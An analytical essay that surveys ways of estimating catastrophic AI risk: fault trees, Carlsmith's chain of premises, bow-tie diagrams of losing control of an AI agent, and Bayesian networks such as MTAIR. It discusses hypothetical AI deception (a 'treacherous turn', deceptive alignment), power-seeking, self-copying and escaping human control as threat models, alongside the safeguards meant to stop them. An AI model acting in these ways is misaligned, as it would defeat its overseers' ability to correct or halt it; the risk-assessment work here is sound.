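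Jackson and colleagues note that people dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values of the main parameters. Most published disputes are about the values, but the example suggests that analysts should often settle the structure first, or at least calculate the result for each structure that somebody defends.

### Bostrom and Goertzel on the same tree

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) assigns numbers to the upper part of ASI-PATH. It uses that part to compare the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the tree, with those of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had criticised the book. The two disagree about three of the six conditions.

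On containment, Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against humans once it is strong. Goertzel replies that sustained deception is hard, so an AI with bad values would reveal them while people could still stop it. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". On human attempts to give an AI safe goals, Bostrom argues that human values are far harder to instill than a simple goal such as calculating digits of pi. Goertzel thinks they are harder to learn than most concepts but still learnable. Bostrom also expects an AI to protect its goals, because it will achieve them better if its future self still has them. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values, though not necessarily ones humans would like.

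Baum and colleagues turned these positions into probabilities themselves, then gave each position a weight for how plausible they found it:

| Condition | Probability if Bostrom is right | Probability if Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

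They set the other three conditions to 1 and multiplied. Bostrom's positions give a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe and Goertzel's 10 per cent. With the weights in the table, the result is 25 per cent:

$$(0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.5) \times (0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4) \times (0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5) \approx 0.25$$

Most of the fivefold gap comes from the AI's goals. Bostrom's figure is 2.25 times Goertzel's for human attempts at safe goals and 1.9 times for the AI's own, but only 1.2 times for containment. With these numbers, settling the dispute over the treacherous turn, perhaps the most famous of the disputed ideas, would change the answer least. This is partly because Baum and colleagues assumed that the dispute has a small effect on containment, since other things, such as takeoff speed, also matter.

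Equal weights give 26 per cent, almost the same as the 25 per cent from the chosen weights. This is a coincidence, because the chosen weights favour Goertzel on two conditions and Bostrom on one, and the differences nearly cancel. Averaging at each condition also assumes that who is right about one condition is independent of who is right about the next. Someone who thinks that either Bostrom or Goertzel is right about everything, with equal chances, would instead average 51 and 10 per cent to get 31.

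Baum and colleagues present the figures as illustrations. They made the estimates with little effort, and they say that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude and that both experts could be mistaken. They also doubt their decision to set the probability that someone builds a seed AI to 1. If it were 10 per cent, the total would fall from 25 to 2.5 per cent.

The fault tree's structure is more useful than its overall risk estimate for thinking about confinement. Bostrom favours keeping an AI project isolated, while Goertzel expects an AI that mixes with people to turn out better. Stronger confinement should make containment less likely to fail, but it could make human values harder for the AI to learn. With the weighted figures, containment fails with probability 0.51 and attempts at safe goals fail with probability 0.55. If stronger confinement cut the first probability by a third, to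 0.34, it would reduce the overall risk only if the second stayed below 0.825. Neither probability is known, but Bostrom and Goertzel could use the tree to argue about the same two quantities.

### Which nodes look dated in 2026

The branch for creating a seed AI is the most out of date. Whole brain emulation is one of its two main types, and "neuromorphic" AI, based partly on the brain, has its own node. The most capable systems of 2026 grew out of large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text. The closest node is probably the "self-improvement specialist", an AI that is good at coding and AI research but below human level in most other respects. Today's models are good at coding and AI research, but they are no longer so weak in other areas.

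The creation of a seed AI is also hard to keep as a single event in the tree. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, wrote that takeover would be a much bigger concern if language models did most of the research at the frontier, which they did not do at the time. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, alongside people. No particular model was the seed, so a new version of the tree would need a variable for how much AI has sped up research.

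Baum also stopped using superintelligence as a milestone and looked for abilities that a takeover might require, such as strategic planning, hacking and social manipulation. He judged that the language models of the time fell well short, above all in planning. That judgement is out of date, since AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but the change of method still seems right. Sotala had already argued that an AI could be dangerous with a few crucial abilities, and that if it had rivals, it might act before it was sure of winning. An AI that failed to take over the world could still kill tens of millions of people, but this would not count as a catastrophe under ASI-PATH's top gate, because the AI never gained a decisive advantage.

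Among the safeguards, complete isolation looks outdated. Barrett and Baum's examples of confinement are an AI that can only answer questions and one with no connection to the outside world, whereas companies now sell agents that act on the internet. Mathematical proof of safe goals has not become standard practice either, and developers rely on training. Enforcement by other AIs is still more relevant, since developers already use some models to monitor others. The three conditions for unsafe action remain the most relevant part, because they would matter however an AI became powerful.

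## Working forwards with an event tree or a chain of premises

An event tree, unlike a fault tree, puts events in order. The number on each branch is the probability of that event given the events before it on the path. Cyber models use the same structure for the successive steps of an attack.

A chain of premises is an event tree in which the analyst follows only one path. At each fork the story either continues towards the catastrophe or stops. The probability of reaching the end is

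$$P(A_1, \dots, A_n) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

This rule holds even if the premises are not independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier premises being true. But whoever estimates the last premise has to imagine a world where all the others have come true, which is hard to do well.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Its top event is an existential catastrophe by 2070, caused by AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS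 systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

The first column of figures gives his probability for each premise, conditional on the premises above it. The second, calculated from the first, gives the chance that each premise is the first to be false.

| Premise | Probability | Story stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 35.0% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13.0% |
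| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 31.2% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.3% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 8.1% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

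The remaining 5.1 per cent is the probability of catastrophe, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. In another 8.1 per cent of cases, AI systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage before people bring them under control. An analyst who chose that damage as the top event would stop after premise 4 and report 13.5 per cent.

Carlsmith describes his figures as unstable. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, their product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he had changed. Small changes to several premises could explain the rise, since raising each of the first five by 5 to 10 percentage points is enough to double the overall estimate.

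An analyst can also drop a premise from the calculation once it has come true. Companies now build and sell AI agents, so the first two premises are much closer to settled than they were in 2021. If both are true, multiplying Carlsmith's original figures for the other four gives 9.9 per cent.

### Where the upstream conditions are

Racing between developers seems to belong under premise 2, but the premise covers more than racing because Carlsmith defines "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Likewise, developers have an incentive to build APS systems if planning and strategic awareness are useful, if the cheapest training methods happen to produce them, or if they are hard to keep out of a sophisticated system. He gives the premise a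 20 per cent chance of being false, mainly because most valuable work might not need these properties. A treaty that slowed the race between companies might hardly affect this premise.

Competition matters more in the next three premises. It can make a doubtful system attractive to deploy (premise 3). Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to start using such systems despite the risk, which puts pressure on the others to follow or fall behind (premise 4). If safer methods cost more or produce weaker systems, cautious developers will also be at a disadvantage when they try to contain the damage (premise 5). Regulation affects the same three premises, since it can make a risky release less attractive and force companies to withdraw systems. Carlsmith does not assume that competition always overrides safety. Drug companies compete hard to be first without an obvious race to the bottom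 on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market prevent one.

None of the six lines therefore shows what weaker competition would achieve. To find out, an analyst has to estimate three of the premises twice. In this invented example, strong and weak competition are equally likely, and the averages match Carlsmith's figures:

| Premise | Strong competition | Weak competition | Average |
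|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| 5 | 55% | 25% | 40% |

With the other premises unchanged, the chance of catastrophe is 13.9 per cent under strong competition and 1.1 per cent under weak competition. Their average is 7.5 per cent, not the 5.1 per cent that comes from multiplying the averages in the table.

### Why long chains tend to give low answers

The gap between 5.1 and 7.5 per cent comes from a mistake that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers typical of long chains. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave each a probability of 50 per cent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent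 chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people judge the later stages by what they believe today. He says they should imagine that the earlier stages have already come true and ask what they would have learned from that. In the example with competition, premise 3 is more likely to come true if competition is strong. Once premise 3 has come true, the probability of strong competition rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and after premise 4 it rises to 85 per cent. The correct figures for premises 4 and 5 are therefore 75 and 50.5 per cent, but an analyst who considers the premises one at a time can easily use 65 and 40 instead.

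Conditioning can also lower a probability. A trillion-dollar accident might frighten governments into acting together, which would make premise 5 less likely. But it would also be evidence that they had failed to act on smaller warnings. Carlsmith considers both effects, and it isn't obvious which is stronger.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people shy away from probabilities near 0 or 1. This matters a great deal when there are many steps:

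$$0.7^6 \approx 0.12 \qquad\qquad 0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

Someone who never assigns any step a probability above 0.9 cannot get an overall probability above 53 per cent from six steps, however good the evidence. Anyone who wants a low answer can add steps, since twelve steps at 0.7 each give about 1 per cent.

Carlsmith knew about these objections and restated his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gives about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, because he deliberately made the versions consistent and himself doubted that the restatement did much to remove bias. However, one election is not much evidence that the method usually fails. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's long calculation about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he wanted to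 see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy.

### Other routes to the same end

A chain can also give too low an estimate if some of its steps aren't necessary. For instance, an AI might escape from a laboratory before anyone decides to deploy it, or somebody might build one out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his estimate a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse an obedient AI.

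These omissions can also mislead someone choosing between policies. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one kind of disaster can make another more likely. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies may keep them away from reckless users, but it also concentrates power. A chain that covers only reckless use would show the benefit of the restriction but leave out the risk it adds.

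In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, instead lists what has to go right for humanity to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI). He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 per cent. His list has separate items for racing, policy and security. Either one organisation must be years ahead, or all the organisations able to build AGI must be cautious and avoid putting much pressure on each other. Governments must not obstruct a group that could use AGI to prevent disaster. The leading team must not leak its technology.

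A chain of premises that leads to survival instead of disaster biases the estimate towards ruin. If survival depends on six independent requirements, each with a 0.7 chance of being met, the chance of survival is 12 per cent and the chance of ruin is 88 per cent. When the same six probabilities were assigned to steps leading to disaster, the chance of ruin was 12 per cent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns about this error, which is the reverse of the one Yudkowsky described.

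Soares replies that his requirements are not independent, because a humanity competent enough to meet one of them would probably meet others too. Survival is therefore more likely than the product suggests. If there is a 20 per cent chance that people are competent enough to meet every requirement, the chance of survival is at least 20 per cent, however long the list is. Soares's pessimism depends more on his doubts about this common cause than on the number of requirements, and he cites the US government's response to Covid as evidence that such competence is unlikely.

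The choice between the two framings may influence people before they assign any numbers. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland suspects that Carlsmith's framing leads readers to estimates that are too low. Lifland would ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how to avoid catastrophe. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, similarly concludes that, for someone with no evidence either way, the relationships between the layers in a model with several layers of protection make disaster more likely than it first seems.

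### Finding the link that is wrong

Carlsmith answered the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*. He agreed that splitting a claim into parts can cause errors, but pointed out that leaving it whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. A person who gives only a total risk of 5 per cent or 80 per cent has also made assumptions about most of the six premises, but has not stated them.

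Writing out the premises lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) lists twelve reviewers, many of whom gave their own probabilities. Christian Tarsney gave the six premises probabilities of 55, 80, 50, 40, 50 and 80 per cent, which multiply to 3.5 per cent. That is close to Carlsmith's total, but a reader who compared only the totals would miss that Tarsney is more worried about premises 3 and 5 and much less worried about premise 4.

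Soares's estimate is above 77 per cent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5 per cent but thinks that figure is much too low. His probabilities fit Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
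| Unsafe deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |

They differ most over the last premise, so evidence about whether people could stop a dangerous AI after its release would do more to settle the argument than better forecasts of when such systems will arrive. A commenter on Soares's list of requirements complained that the list almost takes for granted that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

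Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concentrates on a single link, the thesis that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. He argues that none of the leading defences of this thesis establishes a version strong enough for the argument. If that persuaded someone to halve the probability of premise 3, the total would fall from 5.1 to 2.6 per cent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims with Carlsmith's premises, so it is easier to see which premise each piece of evidence bears on.

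This advantage is smaller for upstream conditions. A critic who thinks that Carlsmith exaggerates competition can't correct a single premise, and must work out how much premises 3, 4 and 5 each depend on it. A Bayesian network could give competition its own node, and researchers have since converted Carlsmith's report into such a network automatically.

### Replacing single numbers with distributions

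Carlsmith's 1 to 40 per cent comes from moving all the premises in the same direction at once. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, varies them independently. If each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, the four possible products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their average is 0.25, but three of the four are below 0.1, because one low factor makes the product small even when the other is high.

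Bates asked 42 people from online forums interested in AI risk for their probabilities on a modified version of Carlsmith's chain. This version had no 2070 deadline, assumed the AI would be invented, and left out catastrophes that people deliberately use an AI to cause. A computer then chose one person's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, while roughly one in twenty was 50 per cent or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that finding out whether we do should take priority over refining the average. The most useful question to study would be whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power, which is also close to where Carlsmith and Soares differ most.

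The essay's headline risk of 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very small probabilities much more influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of the same results is about 9.6 per cent. Readers objected that the lower figure is the wrong one for most decisions, and they seem to be right. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 40 per cent, the probability of catastrophe is about 20 per cent. The geometric mean of odds is 2.5 per cent, and a government that planned on that basis would spend far too little on protection.

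Another objection is that mixing different people's answers treats the premises as independent. If one expert gives each of six premises 0.2 and another gives each 0.9, their own totals are 0.006 per cent and 53 per cent, which average 27 per cent. Picking one of the two experts' answers at random for each premise lowers the average to 2.8 per cent, although neither expert believes the mixed combinations of answers that produce it. In reply, Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers together. The ordinary average rose from 9.6 to 17.3 per cent, and the geometric average from 1.6 to 2.3 per cent. The results were still skewed towards low risks, but mixing the answers had cut the ordinary average almost in half.

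Open Philanthropy awarded the essay a third prize in a 2023 contest but said the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Bates tested a shorter chain with some premises merged, which made very low results rarer but barely changed the geometric mean. The survey still took its questions from Carlsmith's argument, so the distribution reflects disagreement about his premises and does not cover the routes he left out.

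## Bow-tie diagrams and what weakens the safeguards

Competition affects three of Carlsmith's six premises but is not itself a premise. In a bow-tie diagram, an analyst can attach it to each safeguard it weakens, much as safety engineers do with poor maintenance or gaps in training.

### How to draw a bow-tie

The chemical and energy industries have a common handbook on the method, CCPS and the Energy Institute's *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018). One of its examples is a petrol tank that might overflow. An analyst could draw a simple version in six steps:

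1. Put the critical event in the middle. This is the point at which people lose control of something dangerous, here the moment when petrol spills out of the tank.
2. List the causes on the left, such as a delivery that is too large for the tank.
3. List the consequences on the right, such as a fire.
4. Place preventive safeguards on the lines from the causes to the event, such as a system that shuts off the flow when the tank is nearly full.
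5. Place mitigating safeguards on the lines from the event to the consequences, such as firefighting equipment.
6. Ask what could make each safeguard fail or work less well. These are its degradation factors. Missed inspections, for example, could leave the shut-off system broken without anyone noticing. The analyst can then add degradation controls, such as a maintenance schedule, to counter them.

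The order of the middle steps matters little. Koessler and Schuett, who follow an international standard, finish the left side before starting on the right. Some engineers call degradation factors "escalation factors" because the risk along a line escalates when a safeguard on it degrades, as Primatech's *How to Perform Bow Tie Analysis* explains.

A bow-tie diagram can easily list too many safeguards. In *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a conference paper about the handbook, Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) describe a drilling bow-tie with 20 preventive and 32 mitigating barriers. They warn that such a long list can persuade managers that an accident is impossible. Under the handbook's rules, a preventive barrier must be able to stop the threat completely, be independent of the threat and of other barriers against it, and be auditable. These rules usually leave one to five barriers per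 threat. A barrier that responds to events must also include everything needed to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. A shut-off valve alone doesn't qualify, because it needs a sensor and a controller to close at the right moment.

Training, audits and maintenance programmes aren't barriers under these rules either, because they affect many barriers but can't stop an accident on their own. The same is true of most upstream conditions in AI. Racing between companies seldom causes a loss of control by itself, but it often weakens the tests and reviews that should prevent one, so it fits best in step 6. A degradation factor, unlike an input to a fault tree's gates, only has to make a safeguard less reliable.

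One factor can weaken several safeguards. In *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), for example, flooding could make redundant barriers fail together, while fatigue and inadequate training make emergency procedures less effective. Johnson and colleagues advise against attaching such widespread factors to every barrier, because this would clutter the diagram, and mostly leave them to the company's management system. That may suit a refinery, but an analyst modeling AI risk wants to study factors such as racing and weak policy, so it seems better to keep a short list of them and mark every safeguard they affect.

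### A worked example: losing control of an AI agent

In the bow-tie that Touzet and colleagues sketch, humans can lose "effective control" of an AI agent through unexpected new capabilities, rapid self-improvement, or deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves as its developers want only until it can do otherwise. The preventive barriers are red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), limits on computing power, and interpretability tools for examining a model's internal workings. The consequences, on the right of the diagram, are that the agent pursues its own goals, acquires new resources, and has a catastrophic global impact. The mitigating barriers are human oversight of the agent's actions, a prepared incident response, and an internationally coordinated shutdown.

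Touzet and colleagues give these as lists, so an analyst still has to place each barrier on a line. Some of the entries also need changing. "Effective control" is vague, but *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control more precisely for AI agents that work inside the company that built them. It occurs when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. Under that definition, the event means that human oversight has stopped working, so oversight can hardly limit the damage afterwards and belongs on the left, with the preventive barriers. The agent pursuing its own goals is probably part of the event, so the analyst can drop it from the consequences.

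Red teaming and interpretability tools can detect a problem but can't stop it. To count as barriers, they need someone with the authority to hold the agent back. With these changes, and some plausible degradation factors, which the original sketch doesn't include, the bow-tie looks like this:

| Safeguard | Cause or consequence it guards against | Who is responsible | Degradation factors |
|---|---|---|---|
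| Red teaming, with authority to hold the agent back | Unexpected capabilities | Developer | Company racing |
| Limits on computing power | Rapid self-improvement | Developer, or governments if the law sets the limit | Company racing, weak law |
| Interpretability checks, with the same authority | Deceptive alignment | Developer | Company racing |
| Human approval of high-stakes actions | All three causes | Developer | Company racing |
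| Incident response | Agent acquires new resources | Developer | Company racing, weak law, poor security |
| Coordinated international shutdown | Global catastrophe | Governments | Rivalry between states, weak law, poor security |

A company in a hurry may shorten its red teaming, raise its own limits on computing power and move interpretability researchers to product work. It may also give reviewers more requests than they can read carefully and leave the response team short of staff. Racing can therefore weaken all five of the developer's safeguards, so treating them as independent layers overestimates the protection. An analyst can estimate the size of this error using a network with a node for racing.

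Weak law undermines three safeguards: a government's ability to enforce limits on computing power, learn of incidents early and order a shutdown. Poor security undermines both safeguards on the right side of the diagram because the developer and governments may both be unable to find a stolen copy of the model.

Governments are solely responsible for only one of the six safeguards, but much of what they can do consists of degradation controls for the developer's safeguards. For example, a legal minimum for testing time would protect red teaming from the effects of racing. The reviewers and the response team would need separate rules.

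Outsiders find it especially hard to check whether anyone has the authority to hold an agent back. Carlucci and colleagues used AI developers' published safety frameworks and existing law to reconstruct who controls what at a typical developer. They found somebody with the authority to expand an agent's deployment, but nobody named as able to pause or restrict it. Each company may well have such a person, but until it says who that is, outsiders can't confirm that red teaming meets the handbook's standard for a barrier.

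### Recommendations and use in AI

Koessler and Schuett recommended bow-ties to AI companies in 2023, mainly because the method is simple and focuses on safeguards. They cited one earlier bow-tie for AI, which Chin drew in 2022 for the deployment of a harmful system. In one of their examples, a model copies itself during or just after training, and they list access controls as a safeguard both before and after the copying. Controls that failed to prevent the copying may not help much afterwards, so an analyst should not give them full credit twice.

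They also consider bow-ties unsuitable for risks with complex interactions, such as competitive dynamics. A bow-tie is unsuitable for the race itself because each company's haste depends on what the others do, but it can still show which safeguards that haste weakens.

The catalogue of risk sources and measures by Gipiškis and colleagues also lists bow-tie analysis among the techniques that other industries generally accept. In its example, the critical event is an AI providing dangerous information about biological weapons. The preventive barriers are filtering the training data and red teaming, and the mitigating barriers are checking customers' identities and censoring outputs. However, censoring an output stops the information from reaching the user, so it should be on the left, with the preventive barriers. Even specialists can put a safeguard on the wrong side when they haven't defined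 exactly when the event occurs.

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) used bow-ties to find out what developers do about risk. They interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different team building AI agents for users, most often in customer support or information technology. Participants first completed a questionnaire about which risks were relevant to their product. In a roughly hour-long interview, they ranked five of those risks and then drew a bow-tie for one that their team had tried to reduce. They put the risk in the centre, added causes and preventive controls, and then consequences and protective controls. For each control, the interviewer asked what difficulties and trade-offs the team had faced.

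Many of the controls made the agents less independent. Fifteen participants restricted how freely an agent could adapt, for instance by replacing its own choices with a fixed workflow, and seven required users to confirm, approve or revise its actions. Fourteen checked the agent's work, often with a second AI. This is a problem for the bow-tie because the checker may make the same mistakes as the agent. Seventeen participants worried that controls were inconsistent, and one said of such AI checks that "you are introducing another point of failure". Ten struggled to assess the risks, often because they had no reliable correct answers to test against.

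The interview had no step for degradation factors, but participants described several. Twenty-two said that safeguards added to engineering costs, and ten said that safeguards competed with business priorities. Fifteen said that they had limited ownership of some risks, for instance because another team had built the component. Nine had put off work on safeguards because of time pressure, so a bow-tie that includes planned safeguards may contain some that nobody has built yet.

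These results come from one company and from developers who had already worked on risks, so other teams may well have fewer safeguards. The products were ordinary commercial agents, whose risks are very different from the loss of control that Touzet and colleagues discuss. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether drawing a bow-tie made any product safer.

### Limits, and what numbers can add

A bow-tie diagram shows one critical event, so the theft of a model needs one diagram and an attack with the stolen copy needs another. Analysts can chain the two, making a consequence in the first a cause in the second, and the industry handbook has a section on how to do this. But if poor security weakens safeguards in both diagrams, a reader who looks at them separately may not notice the shared cause.

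Carlucci and colleagues decided against bow-ties because people might lose control gradually, without a clear trigger that could serve as the critical event. They also argue that the method traces accidents to the failure of individual parts and misses dangers that arise from how working parts interact.

People can also fill in a bow-tie without finding out whether the safeguards work. Johnson and colleagues suggest colouring each barrier green if it is effective, yellow if partly effective, red if not, and white if nobody has current information. They also want regular meetings to review whether the operation can safely continue with its barriers in that condition. An outsider would have to leave most of the safeguards in the AI example white, which would at least show how little the public knows about them.

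Drawing safeguards as separate boxes on a line also makes them look independent, when they may share a weakness, as in the AI example, or even interfere with each other. Arnaboldi and Aspinall (2022), in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, use Facebook's outage of October 2021 to show this. A faulty update got past an automatic check, and the company's services went offline for about six hours. A security measure then prevented engineers from repairing the servers remotely, so they had to go to the servers in person. An AI company that locks down its systems during an incident could delay its own response team in the same way.

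Some of these problems are easier to handle in a formal bow-tie. Arnaboldi and Aspinall define the diagram mathematically as a pair of trees, one for causes and one for consequences, to which an analyst can add probabilities. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, go further and let the reliability of each barrier depend on the state of the system and its surroundings. If *R* is how often something happens and *s* is that state, then

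$$R(\text{event} \mid s) = R(\text{cause} \mid s) \times \prod_i P(\text{barrier } i \text{ fails} \mid s)$$

Suppose a company builds two agents a year with dangerous unexpected capabilities, red teaming misses 10 per cent of them, and human approval fails to stop 20 per cent of the ones it misses. The company then loses control 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 times a year on average, or once in 25 years. The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently in any given state. An analyst can account for racing by including it in the state, so that both failure rates rise when competition is strong.

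Hartsell and colleagues tested their method on a simulated self-driving car. Heavier rain, a degradation factor, made the car's emergency braking less likely to work, and a radar failure disabled the braking entirely. Over 600 simulated drives, the estimated risk correlated strongly with actual collisions. Analysts can measure the effect of rain on braking in a simulator, but the effect of racing on red teaming is much harder to measure. They would probably have to ask experts to estimate it. Other researchers have converted whole bow-ties into Bayesian networks, which can include racing as a common cause.

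## Bayesian networks of transformative AI risk

The Bayesian network for the hurried company had five variables and described a single release. A few researchers have tried to represent the whole argument about catastrophe from transformative AI in one network. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

### A map of the disagreements

In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disagreements about the dangers of AI, with arrows showing how the answer to one question affects the answers to others. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* set out to extend this diagram and turn it into a probabilistic model. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the project's first year, and volunteers from elsewhere joined the team. In 2021 the team published a preliminary version in a series of posts,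 *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, partly to get criticism from readers.

The map is too large to take in at once, so the team divided it into modules, each a smaller network. The first modules cover progress in hardware, AI methods and neuroscience, a race between developers, and analogies such as the evolution of human intelligence. They lead to modules on how people might build "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work humans do, and on how quickly it would then improve. Another module covers whether training might produce a system that pursues learned goals of its own. Others cover several lines of safety research, and the last modules represent the failure modes.

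The team built the map in Analytica, a commercial program for decision models. Once every variable has a probability or a range, the program can draw values at random thousands of times and count how often each failure occurs.

An arrow in MTAIR means only that information about one variable should change the estimate of another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, the speed of human evolution may be evidence about how fast AI will improve, but it won't cause the improvement. Such arrows are reasonable in a map of arguments, but they limit its use for policy, because changing a variable may not have the effects that observing it would suggest. To predict what a new law would achieve, an analyst first has to work out which arrows are causal.

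### One path through the map

One path starts with whether HLMI would be an agent with goals. If it is, it is more likely to try to improve itself or design a successor. Whether it could succeed is disputed separately, but if it could, takeoff might be very fast. A fast takeoff widens the lead of the first project to build HLMI, and its rivals may give up or let it absorb them. That project is then more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, unless governments, laws or other AI systems stop it. If it gains the advantage and has catastrophic aims, the path ends in the failure mode "catastrophically misaligned HLMI".

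Speed also makes catastrophic aims more likely, because people have less time to notice and correct an AI's misbehaviour. It is therefore a common cause, as in ASI-PATH. Its effect on gradual loss of control, MTAIR's other main failure mode, is less clear. That failure can happen only if nobody gains a decisive advantage, which is less likely in a fast takeoff. But faster growth gives people more reason to leave decisions to AI, and a society that depends on AI can't easily switch it off.

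Part of this path contains a calculation. MTAIR assumes that a project has effectively taken over once it produces more than half of the world's output, even if it never attacks or deceives anyone. If the project starts with a share *s* of world output, and its output relative to everyone else's doubles every *T* months, it reaches half after

$$t = T \times \log_2 \frac{1-s}{s}$$

Suppose a project starts with 0.1 per cent of world output. If its relative size doubles every six months, it needs about five years, and rivals will probably catch up before then. If it doubles every month, it needs ten months, so a one-year lead would be enough. The team treats this route as a lower bound on the chance of a decisive advantage, since a project might get there sooner by manipulating people. They point out that Hitler took control of Germany without first owning half its economy.

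### What MTAIR left unfinished

In 2021 the team said the quantitative half of the project was still largely a plan. They wanted to collect probabilities from experts and let users substitute their own. The 2022 report describes a first software version that can accept these probabilities, but this is still far from a tested estimate of the risk.

The team was also still working on the module about whether HLMI would behave like an agent that maximises a fixed goal, and hadn't settled how some lines of safety research would reduce the risk. They thought their failure modes relied too much on yes-or-no logic. The model leaves out a world in which some HLMI systems are safe and others are not, though this seems at least as plausible as a world with only one kind.

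Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, started with a smaller model. They put Carlsmith's premises into Analytica and extended the model from there, for instance by combining its result with evidence from outside the argument. Some people who discussed the model with them wanted this outside evidence, such as market interest rates that don't suggest investors expect a catastrophe, to count as much as the model's own estimate. The weight given to outside evidence can change the answer as much as a disputed premise can, and the network provides no basis for choosing it.

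### Pilditch's network of misaligned AI

Pilditch, a specialist in modelling inference rather than in AI, built a network with only 11 yes-or-no variables and put numbers on all of them. To cause a catastrophe in this model, an AI needs what a murder suspect needs: a motive (misaligned goals), the means (enough power) and an opportunity (a way around human control). Somebody also has to build the AI. The table gives the central estimates for 2070, with the wording simplified. Combinations not listed have probability zero.

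| Variable | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is feasible and affordable | none | 65% |
| 2. A viable design exists | none | 65% |
| 3. Users can't see the AI's dangerous features | none | 50% |
| 4. The AI's surroundings would let it cause a catastrophe | none | 20% |
| 5. Users don't understand those surroundings | none | 40% |
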